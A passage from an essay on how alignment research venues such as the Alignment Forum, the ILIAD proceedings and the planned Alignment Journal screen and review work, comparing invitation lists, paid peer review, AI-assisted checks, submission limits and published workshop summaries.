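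The group usually ends up agreeing, but sometimes on the wrong option. Suppose B succeeds 51% of the time. In ten trials, it has about a 35% chance of succeeding four times or fewer, which would make it look worse than A. If everybody hears about a few unlucky results at once, they may all switch to A. Nobody then tests B, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. If the scientists are less connected, some miss those results and keep testing B, perhaps long enough to discover that it is better.

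*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) calls this harm from dense communication the Zollman effect. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), which discusses how to organise a large astronomy project, explains that less connected communities in these models are more likely to reach the truth but take longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect occurs only in a narrow range of cases, when the problem is hard, there are few scientists and little data, and the two options are almost equally good. If B succeeded 60% of the time and each scientist made 100 trials, a scientist would have less than a 2% chance of seeing B succeed in fewer than half of them. Bad luck would then seldom mislead anyone, and the scientists would have little reason to limit communication. *Temporal Network Epistemology*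 also found that the results depend heavily on the numbers chosen. When the connections between people changed over time, the group was less likely to agree on the right answer than in most of the fixed networks used for comparison.

Parts of alignment research may fall within this narrow range, because they have few experienced researchers and no decisive experiments. But the model does not support putting all the insiders in one closed group. A private workshop or shared office connects its members closely, which in the model makes them more likely to abandon a good idea together. Outsiders can continue to explore alternatives, but insiders benefit only if they hear about the results and trust them. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on whether a trial succeeded. Alignment researchers often don't, so separate groups could disagree indefinitely without learning from each other.

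Critics of AI research sometimes want a sheltered place to talk too. Three scholars who felt alienated in technical AI research communities wrote *Abstracted Away* (2026). They found a group of critical technology scholars based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, and one of them hosted a reading group there on a paper about eugenic ideologies behind modern AI. Their own paper began as a conversation about why this had felt so much better than their usual research settings. MIRI's researchers valued their closed retreats for a similar reason, but these three scholars then published an argument that the people they criticised could read and answer.

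The case for sheltering the whole field is weaker than it was when the Alignment Forum opened. Saphra, quoted in Transformer, calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and the field's ideas no longer need a few dozen sympathetic people to survive. Its researchers now advise governments and work at the leading AI companies, so their shared mistakes can do more damage. People with unpopular ideas are now the most likely to need shelter, including some who think the field started from the wrong assumptions.

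## Which other designs could protect quality?

People in and around alignment research have tried or proposed several ways to protect a discussion besides an invitation list. These differ in how much work they require from moderators or reviewers, how many good contributions they lose, whether rejected authors learn why, and whether outsiders can see the result and answer it. The Alignment Forum's current queue is open and takes little work to run, but rejected authors get little explanation, and nobody has measured how much good work it turns away.

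### The Proceedings of ILIAD

The organisers of ILIAD, the conference on the scientific foundations of alignment, began with peer review. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) report that some academics think alignment researchers do sloppy work and reinvent published work, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, care too much about credentials and avoid the hard problems. The editors saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms, and wanted a venue that combined the careful reading of a good journal with the speed of a forum.

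The editors released the first issue, with nine workshop papers, in April 2025, about eight months after the conference. They called the delay "silly" and set a two-month limit for the future. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, so they didn't need to find reviewers. But they assigned the papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the editors had trouble keeping the standard consistent. They thought the overall quality was good, though they were judging their own selection.

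For the second issue, linked to the August 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the editors offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. *An Alignment Journal* puts the total at about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to continue the discussion after the conference. The conference had also given everyone a deadline, so it is hard to tell whether the money helped.

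The $850 included $100 for one reviewer to write a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper that appears beside the authors' own summary. It can give newcomers details that a karma score can't. One accepted paper, by Abram Demski, is about when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would trust itself enough not to modify itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the paper's definition of a fair decision problem might be useful well beyond that question. He also warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic.

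The editors had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over these texts, but there was very little conflict. The nine papers in the first issue and at least three from the second are public with their reviewer abstracts. ILIAD's *Announcing*, the call for applications to a third conference in August 2026, does not mention proceedings.

### The Alignment Journal

In March 2026 Jess Riedel, an editor of the proceedings, and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, a permanent journal built on the same ideas. It has started as another invitation-only venue. In its most recent plans, the journal was inviting submissions from researchers whose papers it had selected, though anyone with a suitable manuscript could ask for an invitation. It intended to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It had named its editors and set out its standards, but had not yet announced any published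 papers.

The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had argued with Oliver Habryka about how LessWrong treats academics, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. The full board will hear appeals, and members of a separate advisory board may take complaints about the editors. Peter Hase had no comparable way to appeal or complain when his applications to the Alignment Forum went unanswered.

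The journal plans to pay reviewers more than ILIAD did. Under one draft schedule, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who turned in an ordinary report on a 20-page paper a week early would get $600. The editors think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. On those figures, review would add between 1.5% and 6% to the cost.

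That is affordable for a small journal but not for a busy forum. Reviewing the roughly 2,000 posts that the Alignment Forum had by August 2021 would have cost about $6 million at the same rate. Many government researchers and some foreign students also can't accept payment, and reviewers may suspect that the editors pay more for favourable reports.

When a paper passes the editors' first check, the journal will announce it publicly, and anyone can volunteer to review it. The editors will choose among the volunteers by expertise. A specialist unknown to the board can therefore take part, which an invitation-only workshop rarely allows. Reviewers will stay anonymous while they discuss the paper in private with its authors. If the editors accept the paper, they will publish the reviewers' names by default.

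The public will be able to work out which papers the journal reviewed but never published. The editors recognised that this might deter some authors, but they received more positive feedback than negative. Outsiders will also be able to read the rejected papers, because every submission must already be on a public preprint site. They won't see the reviewers' objections, though, and the editors concede that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected.

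The ILIAD proceedings host no public comments because the editors can't moderate them, but authors can post their papers on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where readers can discuss them. When a reader asked for each paper to link to these discussions, Riedel replied that the editors might add links if the author agreed.

The journal will probably lose more good work through its narrow scope than through anything else. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They will normally decline interpretability results without review if the paper includes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will also decline surveys without "deep synthesis", so Hase's summary of 70 interpretability papers might not have qualified. The journal is unlikely to review work on the ethics,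 governance or social effects of AI at first, so it offers little to many of the field's outside critics.

The reason is that the editors want to publish work that machine learning conferences serve badly, and a new journal can find good reviewers for only so many subjects. Some important work may also be hard to review. When asked about speculative philosophy, Riedel wrote that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters, but that the editors also had to ask whether reviewers could improve such work. The journal does welcome refutations and failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the author can explain the failure. Researchers elsewhere could then avoid repeating it, which they can't do when an organisation keeps its failures private.

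### What software can check

The journal also plans to use language models to find reviewers and to look for mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm. If the checks prove accurate, software may eventually return a flawed manuscript before any editor reads it. The authors would get an explanation and could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems. A mistaken rejection would delay a paper but not rule out its publication. LessWrong's automatic rejection of AI-written posts is harsher, because an author can't resubmit the same text with a note that the software was wrong.

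The Alignment Journal bases its plans partly on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review, for under $1 a paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including detecting technical errors. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things a human would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI reviews were weak at assessing whether a paper was new or important, which is often the hardest thing to judge about an unknown author's idea.

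For now, software can save reviewers some work but can't replace their judgment. The journal expects to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions. The editors hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. *An Alignment Journal* promises figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, so outsiders can check whether the experiment is working.

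In the discussion of *An Alignment Journal*, some readers wanted to use money to discourage weak submissions. One suggested that authors pay a deposit, which reviewers would keep if they rejected the paper as worthless. An editor liked the idea but expected trouble with the universities and institutes that employ many authors. Another reply cited *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fee for almost anyone who asks and has not been overrun with bad papers. Its editors seem to manage by rejecting weak papers before review. But *Quantum* is ten years old and serves an established science, so an alignment journal may attract more amateurs.

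### Proposals for the Alignment Forum

A journal can't replace quick public discussion, so some people would rather change the Alignment Forum. In 2021 Hase suggested dividing it into one channel for members and another for new posters, so that members could judge newcomers' work without visiting LessWrong. Two years later a LessWrong user proposed a clearly labelled section lower on the forum's front page for alignment posts that met LessWrong's standard but not the forum's. Newcomers would get a more professional-looking place for their work, and LessWrong could show fewer AI posts to readers who came for other subjects.

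Habryka did not want to separate the Alignment Forum from LessWrong, because he feared losing users and thought LessWrong's culture was good for alignment research. A second section could avoid both problems by keeping the shared database. His team was also short of time. The new section would need some programming but little extra reading, because LessWrong's moderators already check first posts. Experts could ignore the section, which would protect them from weak posts but might leave newcomers talking mostly to each other.

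Trial memberships would let candidates show what they could do on the forum. Habryka worried about disappointing candidates, partly because he had been frustrated when his own internships didn't lead to job offers, even though he had known an offer was unlikely. Hase asked whether failing a trial was really worse than never getting one. The forum could reduce the risk to quality by letting trial members post but not promote other people's work, so that a poorly chosen member could add only their own posts. Someone would still have to read those posts and decide who stayed.

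Sharing the work would be easier if members ran the review queue. One commenter suggested copying Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where trusted users handle much of the reviewing. Habryka preferred to run the queue in-house for a few months, learn what went wrong, and then perhaps ask for volunteers. That was sensible in 2021, but the forum's published rules still leave the decision to administrators.

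Each member could have little to read. Twenty submissions a month would be at least ten times the number of requests the forum got before the queue opened. Even then, if two of 50 members read each submission, the average member would read less than one a month. Members could also choose subjects they knew, which would help with blind spots like the one Habryka admitted to about interpretability. But most members had rarely promoted anything when they were free to, so the forum would probably have to assign submissions rather than just ask for help.

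A member-run queue could also make reviewers too cautious. In 2023 a LessWrong user offered to help approve newcomers' comments, and suggested removing that power from anyone who let too many bad ones through. Helpers would then have a reason to reject every doubtful comment, because nobody would count the good ones they rejected. Having a second person check a random sample of rejections would correct this with little extra work.

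The forum's FAQ still includes neither the acceptance rate nor the sample track records that Hase asked for. An acceptance rate would take almost no effort to publish, but would be easy to misread. In the earlier worked example, moderators approve 31% of submissions before an influx and 14% afterwards, although they apply the same standard. Candidates would learn more from examples of accepted and rejected work.

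The simplest proposal was to put a link to the LessWrong version under every post. Several people in the 2021 discussion had not understood that non-members could comment through LessWrong, and one pointed out that hardly anyone reads a manual. Another suggested the link, which would take moderators almost no time and might bring in many short corrections from visiting experts. But it would also make the connection between the two sites more obvious, which Hase thought would put academics off.

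### Limiting how much each person submits

A venue can also limit how much people submit without choosing who may submit. For example, it could accept at most five submissions a year from each author, publish them all under their authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work.

A limit of five submissions a year per person would restrain only the most prolific authors. Even if every submission had a single author, 200 people could send in 1,000 a year without breaking it.

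The video might do more for quality, because authors who don't understand their own arguments would risk revealing that in public. It could also help some people whom LessWrong's rules on AI writing exclude. A non-native speaker who used a language model to tidy up a post could show in a video that the ideas were their own, though some people would find speaking English harder than writing it. But moderators would have to watch the videos, and LessWrong's moderators try to spend only a few minutes on each newcomer.

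A fixed limit would also be fairer to dissenters than LessWrong's rate limits, because it would be the same for everyone, regardless of votes.

The table compares the main designs. The entries for the forum proposals and the submission limit are estimates, because the Alignment Forum has not tried any of them.

| Design | Work for moderators or reviewers | Good contributions lost | Do rejected authors learn why? | Can outsiders see and answer? |
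|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Journal | High; about $3,000 a paper in reviewers' pay | Probably many outside its theoretical scope | Yes after full review; less certain if editors decline a paper at once | They can read papers but may have to answer elsewhere |
| Second section on the Alignment Forum | Low, if LessWrong's existing check is enough | Few, though experts may ignore the section | Yes, through LessWrong's log | Yes |
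| Trial memberships | High | Some, if candidates dislike being on trial | Only if someone has time to tell them | Yes, through LessWrong |
| Queue run by members | Moderate, but shared | Fewer than now, if members review subjects they know | Yes, if members must give a reason | Yes, through LessWrong |
| Five submissions per author, with videos | High if many people submit, since someone has to watch the videos | Few from the limit itself; some authors may avoid the video or the publicity | Only if reviewers give reasons | They can see every submission; whether they can answer depends on the venue |

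### Publishing edited records of closed meetings

None of these designs lets outsiders see the discussion at a closed workshop. Organisers can publish a record afterwards, but how useful it is depends on what they include. *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, FAR.AI's page on a meeting in December 2023, lists subjects that the researchers debated, such as interpretability and the oversight of AI systems, but outsiders can't learn from the list which objections came up or whether anyone answered them. MIRI published much more in 2021, when it released its private debates almost unedited, but few people will read logs that long.

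The reviewer abstract suggests a design between private and public discussion. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel describe their ideal review process as a forum discussion among people chosen for their expertise, which stays confidential until one of them writes up the result. Workshop organisers could do much the same by paying a participant to summarise the strongest objections to each talk and the speaker's replies. After the speaker had corrected the summary, the organisers could post it on LessWrong for anyone to answer. At the $100 ODYSSEY offered per abstract, summaries of 20 talks would cost $2,000.

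Speakers would need some say over the text, or they might stop talking freely. But a veto could go too far. *An Alignment Journal* would let authors withdraw a paper if they can't accept the reviewer's wording, and a speaker with the same power might block the most damaging objection. Organisers could limit this by letting speakers correct errors and remove confidential details but not delete criticism. Even a good record would help only people who wanted to follow the argument. It would not give a newcomer the personal introductions and detailed feedback that Lim got at the London workshop.
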